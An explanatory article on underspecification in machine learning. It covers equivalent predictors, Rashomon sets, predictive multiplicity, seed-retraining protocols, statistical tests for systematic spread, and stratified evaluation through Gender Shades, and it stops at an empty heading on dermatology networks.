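# Stress tests for underspecification: stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations compared

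## What underspecification is and why held-out accuracy cannot reveal it

A machine-learning training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many systems that score equally well on the standard test but behave differently on other data. Forty researchers named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) published the journal version, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, hospital records and genomics. The word is also used for prompts that leave out part of what the user wants. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) deals with that separate problem in models that write code.

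A *predictor* is a single trained model, treated as a function that, for example, takes a photograph of a mole and returns "melanoma" or "harmless". A *pipeline* is everything that turns training data into a predictor. It includes the architecture (the general form of the function), the handling of the data, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the function to fit the data), the random seed (a number that fixes every chance event in training) and the rule for when to stop. D'Amour and colleagues also include validation of the predictor, which is the step where the problem begins.

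Developers usually validate a predictor by setting aside a random part of their data, training on the rest, and measuring how often the predictor is right on the part they set aside. That share is the *held-out accuracy*. Because the split is random, the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, so people also call this the i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed". The test is good at detecting a predictor that has memorised its training examples and learned nothing general, but it gives no information about kinds of input that the distribution does not contain.

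The *equivalent set*, written F*, is the set of predictors that a pipeline could return with near-equal held-out accuracy. A pipeline is *underspecified* when its F* contains predictors that behave differently outside the held-out test. How close accuracies must be to count as near-equal is a judgement. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, gathered figures from medical-imaging studies that had trained the same model several times with different seeds. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on scores from 0 to 1, and they took 0.01 as typical. In that field, then, a gap of one percentage point between two predictors is weak evidence that either is better.

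### Eight strings and three rules

Hinns, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *An Initial Study of Machine Learning Underspecification using Feature Attribution*, offer an example small enough to check by hand. Their dataset D1 holds eight strings of five bits, four with the label POS (positive) and four with the label NEG (negative):

- POS: 01101, 11101, 11111, 01111
- NEG: 00000, 00010, 10010, 10000

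The task is to predict the label from the string. Three one-bit rules do it without error:

- **Rule 2:** a string is POS if its second bit is 1.
- **Rule 3:** a string is POS if its third bit is 1.
- **Rule 5:** a string is POS if its fifth bit is 1.

As Hinns and colleagues observe, D1 gives no reason to prefer any of these three rules to the others. Of the 32 possible five-bit strings, exactly eight have the same value in bits 2, 3 and 5, and those eight make up D1. Suppose a developer collects ten thousand more strings from a source that yields only strings of this sort, and holds out half of them for testing. Every new string will be a copy of one of the eight, so all three rules will score 100%, however many strings the developer collects.

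The rules disagree on the remaining 24 strings. For 01000, Rule 2 gives POS while Rules 3 and 5 give NEG. Any two of the rules disagree on 16 of the 32 strings, so if Rule 2 is correct, Rule 5 is right on only half of all inputs. Any labelling of the other 24 strings is compatible with D1, so 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, classifiers fit D1 perfectly. A pipeline limited to one-bit rules can return three of them, and a more flexible pipeline can return many more. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) bases its formal definition on a similar count, the number of ways to fit the data that yield different predictions on another distribution.

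Suppose Rule 2 is the intended rule. Nothing in D1 supports this, so the developer has to get that knowledge from somewhere else. Hinns and colleagues supply it with a second dataset, D2, which adds 01001 and 11100 as POS and 00001 and 10111 as NEG. Only Rule 2 fits the added strings. They conclude that more data usually helps against underspecification, but the example supports only the narrower claim that data helps when it breaks the correlation between the bits. Four such strings are enough to single out Rule 2, whereas ten thousand that preserved the correlation could not.

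*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The developer of D1 wants the rule "use bit 2", but the pipeline only enforces correct answers on the held-out strings. Which rule the model learns then depends on the seed, the order of the data or some other detail that nobody chose for its effect on the rule.

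An epidemic has the same structure, and D'Amour and colleagues use one as an early illustration. The textbook model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average length of an infection in days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows roughly as e^((β − 1/D)t), where t is the time in days. Early case counts therefore determine the difference β − 1/D but not β or D individually. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, including any days from those weeks that a modeller holds out. But at the start each infected person infects βD others, which is 3 people under the first pair and 1.4 under the second. If neither epidemic is controlled, the first eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about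 51%.

*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) reports that the problem did not fade as predictors improved over the preceding decade, even though a model that matches the world very closely has less room to be wrong about how the world works. The gains in vision and language came from searching ever larger spaces of models, and the best-performing models often relied on features that people cannot see or would treat as secondary.

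### Structural failures are a different problem

Some failures in deployment have another cause. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink and ran the pictures through a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device. The network correctly cleared 90 of the 107 harmless moles (84.1%) without ink, but only 49 (45.8%) with it. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was common in the melanoma photographs used for training.

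If surgical ink was common in the melanoma photographs used for training, it was also common in any held out from the same collection, so a predictor that responds to ink gains held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues use this as an example of a *structural failure*, in which the best held-out score requires a misleading feature and every well-trained predictor therefore shares the fault. Retraining will not help, so the developer has to change the data or the objective, and may have to accept a lower score on the old test.

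In an *underspecified failure*, a sound predictor with the same held-out score exists, but the pipeline may not return it. D1 is an example, since Rule 2 and its rivals all score 100%. The failure would become structural if the instrument that records bit 2 misread it in one string out of twenty, while bits 3 and 5 still matched the label every time. Rule 2 would then score 95%, and Rules 3 and 5 would still score 100%. A pipeline that picks the one-bit rule with the best held-out accuracy could return Rule 3 or Rule 5, but it would not return Rule 2 with any seed.

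The two are harder to tell apart outside a toy example. Winkler and colleagues showed that ink misleads the one network they tested, but their results cannot show whether the same pipeline could have produced an equally accurate network that ignores ink. That would require evidence about other networks the pipeline could produce. D'Amour and Heller provide some evidence of this kind for a pipeline that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, which contain both physiological signals from the patient's body and operational signals from the way the hospital works. They report that predictors with practically the same held-out score differed in how much they relied on each kind of signal. The held-out score therefore does not determine how heavily a predictor relies on operational signals, which points to underspecification. This finding does not establish whether a predictor that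 ignored operational signals altogether would score as well.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Much of the related research goes under other names. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often reach about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a definition. Fix a class of models F, a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε. The *Rashomon set* is

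R(ε) = { f ∈ F : E L(f, Z) ≤ E L(f_ref, Z) + ε },

that is, every model in the class whose expected loss L on a random case Z exceeds the reference model's by at most ε. Other papers replace the expected loss with the error on a particular dataset. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the error on a test set, which brings the Rashomon set close to F*. One difference remains. The Rashomon set contains every good model in the class, including models that no training run would ever find, while F* contains only what the pipeline could return.

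*Predictive multiplicity* is a narrower notion. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term where models with nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same individuals in the dataset. There is none in D1, because rules 2, 3 and 5 give the same label to every string in it and differ only in the reason. The paper uses a very similar picture to show the Rashomon effect without predictive multiplicity, and proves a bound that explains why this happens. When two binary classifiers disagree on a case, one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the better model has error R and its competitor at most R + ε, the bound is 2R + ε, which is zero when both are perfectly accurate. This bound does not limit underspecification, which concerns behaviour on other data. The rules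 that agree on all of D1 disagree on half of all possible strings.

Researchers disagree about how much predictive multiplicity occurs in practice, partly because they measure it differently. In data on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement in prison records from Catalonia. They built 78 similarly accurate scoring models whose coefficients varied widely, and two models drawn at random still agreed about a random person 91% of the time. But the 17% is the worst case over all competing models, while the 9% disagreement in Catalonia is an average over pairs. The two results are proportionally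 closer on a more comparable measure, the share of people who would receive a different prediction from at least one model, which is 44% for COMPAS and roughly 30% for Catalonia. Singh and Castillo also suggest that their models' predictions may have been more similar because the models had to satisfy extra constraints, such as never raising the risk score for signs of rehabilitation.

Predictive multiplicity matters most to the people on whose cases equally accurate models disagree. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that it bears on European law, which they read as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. After reviewing 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) proposed a broader definition in *Systemizing Multiplicity*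 that also covers underspecification. They define multiplicity as two models matching on every metric used to select them but differing on some other metric that matters. An underspecified pipeline fits this definition because it yields models that match on held-out accuracy but behave differently on other data.

### Contracts and stress tests

Held-out accuracy is normally necessary for a useful predictor, but D'Amour stresses that it is often not sufficient. The developer of D1 needs a further requirement that a predictor can fail. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call such a requirement a *contract* in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that to trust an AI system is to believe that it will keep to a particular contract, and that no one can discuss that trust usefully until the contract is explicit. A contract may cover any behaviour that someone finds useful,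 not just correct answers. It also depends on context. For example, a medical classifier may keep to its contract for patients like those in its training data and break it for others.

A *stress test* is an evaluation on specially chosen inputs that can falsify such a contract. For D1, one contract might be that changing bit 5 never changes the label. We can test this by changing the last bit of 01101 to get 01100 and comparing the outputs. Rule 5's label changes from POS to NEG, which breaks the contract. Rules 2 and 3 both pass, although Rule 3 is just as wrong as Rule 5 about what makes a string positive. Failing a stress test refutes the contract, but passing doesn't rule out faulty predictors that the chosen inputs could not catch. Testing for dependence on bit 3, for example, requires someone to think of that possibility first.

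D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into three kinds. A *stratified evaluation* compares performance across subgroups, or strata, of one test set. A *shifted evaluation* measures average performance on data deliberately drawn from a different distribution than the training data. A *contrastive evaluation*, such as the test of bit 5, compares a predictor's outputs on an input and on modified copies of that input. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate-cancer prediction, repeats this classification and also lists Hinns and colleagues' proposal to compare the predictors' explanations.

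A predictor that fails any of the three stress tests is unfit for the purpose in the contract. The failure does not show whether the fault is structural or whether another run of the same pipeline would have avoided it. To find out, a developer has to test several predictors from the equivalent set, and the easiest way to get them is to retrain with different random seeds.

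## Producing equivalent predictors and reading the spread of their scores

When several predictors have the same held-out accuracy, the spread of their stress-test scores helps to distinguish an underspecified failure from a structural one. The cause is likely structural if all of them fail to the same degree. If some fail badly and others hardly at all, held-out accuracy did not constrain this behaviour, which depended instead on some arbitrary detail of training.

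### The retraining protocol

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* follows the same procedure in each of its deep-learning case studies:

1. Pick a part of the pipeline that nobody has a strong reason to set one way or another, usually the random seed.
2. Change it and retrain, several times over, with the data and everything else fixed.
3. Confirm that the resulting predictors have nearly equal held-out scores.
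4. Run the stress test on every predictor.
5. Compare the spread of the stress-test scores with the spread of the held-out scores.

Suppose a pipeline for the five-bit strings of D1 returns Rule 2, Rule 3 or Rule 5 depending on the seed. Ten retrainings with different seeds return Rule 2 four times and Rules 3 and 5 three times each. All ten predictors score 100% on held-out strings, so the held-out spread is zero. On the full set of 32 strings, with Rule 2 as the correct rule, the four Rule 2 predictors score 100% and the other six score 50%. The standard deviation of these scores is about 26 percentage points, due entirely to the seed.

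D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers from scratch, fine-tuned 30 more from one shared pretrained network, and fine-tuned ten networks for each of two medical tasks. (Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a narrower task.) For language, they pretrained one model five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. In the kidney-injury study, they also varied the recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next, and trained each of three designs with five random seeds.

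The choice of recurrent unit is less arbitrary than the choice of seed. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish choices that a developer makes for a known effect, choices that follow convention, and purely arbitrary ones. Developers usually choose a recurrent unit by convention. If the spread appeared only between designs, a developer could study the designs and settle on one, but there is no comparable reason to prefer one seed to another.

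A seed normally controls several chance events, including the starting values of the network's weights and the order of the training data. It seems to matter little which of these the developer varies. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained networks thousands of times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, against 0.160 when everything random varied. After long training, a network with a single starting weight multiplied by 1.001 disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, while networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a language model with 300 million parameters, though from only five runs per condition.

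The third step excludes failed training runs from the comparison. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on a small paraphrase dataset, accuracy differed by more than 15 points between runs. Those predictors are not equivalent, so a spread in their stress-test scores would not be evidence of underspecification.

### Size, unpredictability and systematic differences

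D'Amour and colleagues judge a spread by three criteria, one of which is its size. Where the stress test and the held-out test use the same scale, they compare the two standard deviations. Otherwise they compare the spread with an outside reference, such as the gap between published models of different designs. On one benchmark of social stereotypes, for example, five language models that differed only in their seed covered a wider range of scores than the top six models on the public leaderboard.

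Another criterion is whether held-out scores predict the stress-test scores. If the predictors that do slightly better on the held-out test also do better on the stress test, the developer has set the tolerance for "near-equal" too loosely, and stricter selection on held-out accuracy would remove part of the spread. D'Amour and colleagues check this with the Spearman rank correlation. They rank the n predictors on each test and compare the ranks. If dᵢ is the difference between predictor i's two ranks, and there are no ties,

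ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation ρ is 1 when both tests put the predictors in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Estimating ρ well requires many predictors. With ten, chance alone produces values beyond ±0.65 about one time in twenty. Even with 50 image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues' estimate for one stress test was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.47.

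The remaining criterion is that the differences between predictors be systematic, meaning that one predictor is better than another at this kind of input and did not just get lucky on the test cases. A very large spread can establish this without further analysis, but a smaller one needs a statistical test.

### The sampling-noise objection

A test set is a finite sample, so two equally good predictors will usually get slightly different scores on it. Stress-test sets are often much smaller than ordinary held-out sets, which makes these chance differences larger. Some of the spread in stress-test scores may therefore be due only to the small number of test cases.

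Jordan trained one network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the 10,000 test images. When he split those images into two halves, the quarter of runs that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage on the first half was mostly chance.

To separate real differences from luck, Jordan derived an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy over the whole distribution from which the test set comes. For each test case i, let pᵢ be the share of runs that get it wrong. If the runs' errors on different cases were independent, like tosses of differently weighted coins, the variance of the test-set error rate would be Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n², where n is now the number of test cases. The estimate subtracts this from the variance V that the runs actually show:

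σ̂² = n/(n − 1) · [ V − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n² ].

On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.149 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points, so about 95% of the observed variance was noise.

A simpler approximation works for two classes. Jordan assumes that the runs are jointly calibrated: among images that 30% of runs call positive, for example, 30% really are positive. If true accuracies also hardly differ, the variance from noise is about e/2n, where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test cases. At an error rate of 20%, the scores of equally good predictors will have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points on 3,712 test cases and 1.9 points on 287. Doubling the error rate multiplies the standard deviation by 1.4, so scores also spread more on harder test sets.

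This undermines the simple comparison in step 5 of the protocol, and with it the criterion of size, whenever the stress test is smaller or harder than the held-out test. It also affects the rank correlation. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and observed a standard deviation of 0.118 points in held-out accuracy, against an estimated 0.034 in true accuracy. With that much noise in the held-out score, its correlation with any other score cannot be expected to exceed about 0.034/0.118, or 0.29, even if true held-out accuracy completely determined the other score. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated, but it does mean that a developer cannot use the held-out score to pick the predictor that will do best on the stress test.

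Jordan's results still fit underspecification, which predicts that predictors almost exactly equal on the training distribution will be measurably unequal elsewhere. He tested the same 1,000 networks on three image collections that deliberately differ from ImageNet, and on these the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.18 to 0.26 points, five to eight times the held-out figure. Correcting for noise can strengthen the case. One of the collections, ObjectNet, shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. D'Amour and colleagues' raw spread on it for a similar network was only about twice the held-out spread, while Jordan's corrected figures differ by a factor of five, because most of the held-out spread was noise.

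### Tests for systematic differences

D'Amour and colleagues used several tests to address the objection. For ObjectNet they ran a permutation test, which compares the observed spread with the spread that would arise if errors fell on predictors at random. One way to run it is to start with a table that has a row for each image and a column for each predictor, with a 1 wherever the predictor is wrong. Shuffling the entries within each row keeps the number of predictors that fail on each image but breaks any link between a predictor's errors on different images. After each shuffle, the analyst recomputes every column's accuracy and records the spread, repeating the process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a spread at least as large as the observed spread.

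Suppose two predictors are both right or both wrong on 90 of 100 images, and exactly one is right on each of the other ten. Shuffling assigns the correct answer on each of those ten to either predictor with equal probability. If the first predictor is right on nine of them, the two accuracies differ by eight points, and a split at least that uneven happens in 22 of 1,024 shuffles, or about 2%. If it is right on six, the gap is two points, and a split at least that uneven happens about 75% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues obtained p = 0.002 on ObjectNet and p = 0.203 on the ordinary ImageNet test for their 50 image classifiers trained from scratch. These results agree with what Jordan later found by subtraction.

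They used a different shuffle for subgroups. When accuracy varied more within one skin type than over the whole test set, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the spread within the random groups this produced. This corrects for a subgroup's size, since the random groups have as many images as the real ones, but not for its difficulty. Noise grows with the error rate, so a subgroup of hard images will show a wider spread than a random group of the same size even if all the predictors are equally good on it. Shuffling errors within each image, as in the first test, corrects for both size and difficulty.

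For ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, the score was the AUC, the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. The stress test consisted of 287 images from an unfamiliar type of camera, against 3,712 in the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the ten AUCs on each set and compared the two using the *jackknife*, which estimates how far a statistic depends on the particular cases in a sample. The analyst leaves out one image, recalculates the standard deviation s, puts the image back, and does the same for every other image. If s₍ᵢ₎ is the value without image i and s̄ is the average of these values, the standard error is

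SE = √[ (n − 1)/n · Σ (s₍ᵢ₎ − s̄)² ].

Dividing the difference between the two standard deviations by √(SE₁² + SE₂²) gives a z-value. Theirs was 2.47, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007.

That p-value overstates the evidence. The jackknife estimates how much each standard deviation would change with different images, but it does not remove the noise that makes the standard deviation larger on a small set. If the ten networks were equally good and the two sets equally hard, noise alone would make the spread on 287 images about 3.6 times as wide as on 3,712 (√(3,712/287)). For ten predictors that differ only by noise, the jackknife error is roughly a third of the standard deviation. The expected z-value is then about (3.6 − 1) ÷ (⅓ × √(3.6² + 1²)), or 2.1, not far below 2.47. This calculation is rough because it treats the AUC as a simple average over images, but it suggests that the test could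 not distinguish underspecification from the effect of a small sample. Jordan's subtraction, or a shuffle within images, would be better.

The language experiments have two layers of randomness, and D'Amour and colleagues use an F ratio to find out whether the pretraining seed leaves a mark that survives fine-tuning. With k pretrained models and m fine-tuned copies of each, let y_gi be the score of copy i of model g, ȳ_g the average for model g, and ȳ the overall average. Then

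F = [ m Σ (ȳ_g − ȳ)² / (k − 1) ] ÷ [ ΣΣ (y_gi − ȳ_g)² / (k(m − 1)) ].

F divides the variation between pretraining seeds by the variation within them. (The paper describes the ratio in both directions, but only this one fits its reading of large values as a sign of systematic differences.) If the pretraining seed made no difference, F would be close to 1, and with five models and 20 copies of each it would exceed about 2.5 only one time in twenty. On the stress tests for one language task, F ranged from 4.8 to 25.1.

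D'Amour and colleagues give p-values for these ratios only to indicate scale, because the data probably violate the assumptions of a formal F-test. The ratio also only partly resolves the noise objection. All 100 predictors answer the same test questions, and predictors built from the same pretrained model may be right or wrong by chance on the same ones. A large F shows that the pretraining seed affects scores on that particular test set, but a small test set could exaggerate the effect.

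A developer who can collect more data can check more directly whether sampling noise explains the spread, by enlarging the test set. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points across seeds on held-out recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a public collection from many speakers. The seed with the best held-out score did worst on Common Voice. They also measured the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served accent groups, then measured it again after enlarging the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The sampling uncertainty of the ratio shrank ninefold, but its standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22, and it would have fallen much more if sampling noise had caused the spread.

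Ginjala and colleagues also use the spread to set a rule for comparing two systems trained only once each. If σ is the standard deviation across seeds and scores are roughly normal, two runs of the same pipeline will differ by more than 2.77σ only 5% of the time, so a smaller gap between two systems may be due to the seed alone. They warn that σ has to be estimated from the pipeline in question. When they roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied, the influence of the seed fell sharply on most of their measures.

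### Why retraining gives only a lower bound

Retraining samples from the equivalent set, and a small sample can miss rare members. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models on synthetic statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. The final losses all fell within a band of 5%. They then fine-tuned every model to work out angles between cities in the same part of the world, and tested it on angles that combined cities from the Americas with cities elsewhere. Accuracy on the mixed angles ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. At that rate, a developer who retrained ten times would have a 57% chance of getting no model that reached 0.30, and might conclude that the pipeline always fails. With 50 retrainings, the chance would still be about 6%.

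A more basic limitation is that the optimiser never reaches some predictors that fit the data just as well, whatever the seed. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call their strategy a "conservative indicator". A real spread is evidence of underspecification, but the lack of one does not show that the data and the held-out test determine the behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that many successful applications have much larger sets of equally good models than these experiments found, because a modern pipeline has so many adjustable parts.

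Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad search for such predictors deliberately in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They train several models at once and add two penalties to the usual prediction loss. Both use the input gradient ∇f, a list of numbers that records how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. For every pair of models a and b, the first penalty is

cos²(∇f_a, ∇f_b),

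which is zero when the gradients are at right angles and the two models respond to unrelated changes. On its own this penalty leads to trivial solutions in which each model relies on a few isolated pixels. The second penalty is therefore the squared distance between ∇f and its projection onto the directions in which natural images vary, and it pushes the models towards features that could plausibly differ between real pictures.

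The first experiment used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each of the four agrees perfectly with the label. Ordinary training produced networks that used only the handwritten digit and did no better than chance when the digit was uninformative. With both penalties and some further fine-tuning, a group of eight models included, for each picture, one that could use it nearly as well as a network trained for that picture alone. However, these models are not all equivalent in the sense of F*. A network of this type that relies on the vehicle alone gets at most about 69% right, against nearly 100% for the digit, so their held-out scores would differ.

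Teney and colleagues' experiment with tissue slides from different hospitals is closer to the problem. They took a trained network and retrained only its final layer to recognise tumours. Accuracy on slides from unfamiliar hospitals stayed at about 68% whatever the seed, as expected, since the final layer is a linear classifier and training one normally leads to a single best solution. Adding the first penalty spread accuracies both above and below that figure, so varying only the seed would have made the pipeline look stable when it was not. With both penalties, the best of twelve models averaged about 82%. Accuracy on the original hospitals did not indicate which models would do well elsewhere.

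Retraining shows how much behaviour varies among the predictors that a pipeline returns, which matters to a developer about to run it again. The penalties change the training objective, so the models they produce may be in the wider Rashomon set but outside F*. They show the range of predictors that the data permit, and they can reveal a better predictor that the ordinary pipeline would never return.

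### When retraining costs too much

Few organisations can train a large language model ten times to study the spread. A common alternative is to keep one pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning seed, as D'Amour and colleagues did for their medical networks. This misses any variation caused by the pretraining seed. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models with 14 seeds each, the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed, and only models near the border between success and failure varied much. The seven came from different performance levels, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Still, ten fine-tuning runs from one of the poor models would have produced similarly bad results, and the failure would have looked structural rather than a result of the pretraining seed.

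Approximations that need less computation start from a single trained model. The review by Ganesh and colleagues describes two. One examines the curvature of the loss around the model to find changes that would leave the fit intact, and the other randomly switches off parts of the network. Both explore only predictors close to the original model, so they could miss an equally accurate one that works quite differently.

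Researchers can also use publicly released sets of models trained with different seeds. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides 25 versions of the smaller BERT model, each trained for about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. It also provides the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method that accounts for uncertainty from both random seeds and finite test sets. The method randomly draws seeds and test cases from those available, with repeats allowed, and calculates the average score. Repeating this many times shows how uncertain the average is. The method suits claims about a pipeline's typical behaviour, such as whether a change in training reduces gender bias on average, but does not by itself measure how far apart individual predictors are.

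*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 training runs of models that generate text. Together with the original runs, these give ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but individual answers were less so. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical answers, settled at about 0.5 between models that differed only in their seed. Gender-bias scores varied a good deal, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that small, unreliable benchmarks caused this variation, rather than real differences in bias.

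*DataDecide* (2025) covers models of up to one billion parameters, trained on 25 data recipes with three seeds each. For some recipes, the standard deviation in accuracy across seeds at the largest size reached two percentage points on most tasks. But three runs give only a crude estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters. These differences persisted when only the starting weights varied.

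Researchers who use a released suite still need to check that its members are equivalent. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses ten PolyPythias models of the largest size to study how the seed affects bias, and 25 DataDecide models to study the effect of the data. The ten include seeds 3 and 4, which van der Wal and colleagues had identified as outliers in accuracy, with sudden jumps in loss during training. A difference in bias between one of these and a normal run could come from the failed training. The spread within a suite also reflects the pipeline that produced it, so a company with a much larger model and different data cannot assume that its own spread would be the same.

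The last resort is to test one predictor and, as D'Amour and colleagues recommend, treat the result as a statement about that trained model, not about its architecture or learning algorithm. This may be all a hospital needs to know if it will deploy one fixed network. But if the supplier retrained the network, even on the same data with the same code, the hospital would have to run the stress test again.

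## Stratified evaluation: comparing subgroups of one test set

A stratified evaluation can reuse the ordinary held-out test set if each case has a recorded value for some attribute A, such as skin type. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes splitting the test set by the values of A, calculating the same metric in each stratum and comparing the results. The evaluation tests the requirement that the predictor perform about equally well in every stratum.

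Held-out accuracy leaves room for this contract to fail because it is a weighted average. If stratum a makes up a share w_a of the test set, then

overall accuracy = Σ w_a × (accuracy in stratum a).

A predictor's accuracy could fall by 50 points on a stratum that makes up 1% of the test set, and its overall accuracy would fall by only half a point. Two predictors that differ this much on a small group can therefore count as equivalent on overall accuracy.

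### A rare group in a test set of 1,000

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test cases belong to a rare group, and that predictors P and Q each make 50 errors.

| Predictor | Common group (900 cases) | Rare group (100 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 45 errors, 95% correct | 5 errors, 95% correct | 50 errors, 95% correct |
| Q | 20 errors, 97.8% correct | 30 errors, 70% correct | 50 errors, 95% correct |

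The stratified scores give a reason to prefer P that held-out accuracy does not. Before acting on them, a developer should check how much of the gap between groups could be due to chance. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Q on the rare group, this is 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 61% to 79%. Q's gap of 27.8 points between the groups is six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only ten rare cases and three errors, the accuracy would still be 70%, but the interval would run from 42% to 98%.

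The formula becomes unreliable in small strata. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a standard error of zero to a predictor that gets ten out of ten right. Bowyer et al. recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more reliable for accuracies near 0% and 100%. For ten out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

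### Gender Shades

Stratified evaluation became prominent in face analysis through *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). The paper tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones.

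The services had overall error rates of 6.3% to 12.1%, but the rates were 20.8% to 34.7% on darker-skinned women (types IV to VI) and at most 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. Grouping faces by both skin type and gender revealed a pattern that neither attribute showed alone. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker faces and 4.7% of lighter ones, and almost all of its errors on darker faces were on women. Its error rate was 34.5% on darker-skinned women and 0.7% on darker-skinned men.

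Crossing attributes also leaves few examples in each subgroup. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the portraits were more uniform, to check that differences in photography had not caused the result. Darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates. None of the services misclassified a lighter-skinned South African woman, but the dataset contains only about 27 such women. Zero errors in 27 cases is compatible with a true error rate as high as 12% by the Wilson formula.

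By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions. On the same portraits, the gap in error rate between the worst- and best-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* reports that Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found similar disparities in Amazon's service, which misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. These audits did not test retrained copies of the same model.

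### Ten dermatology networks

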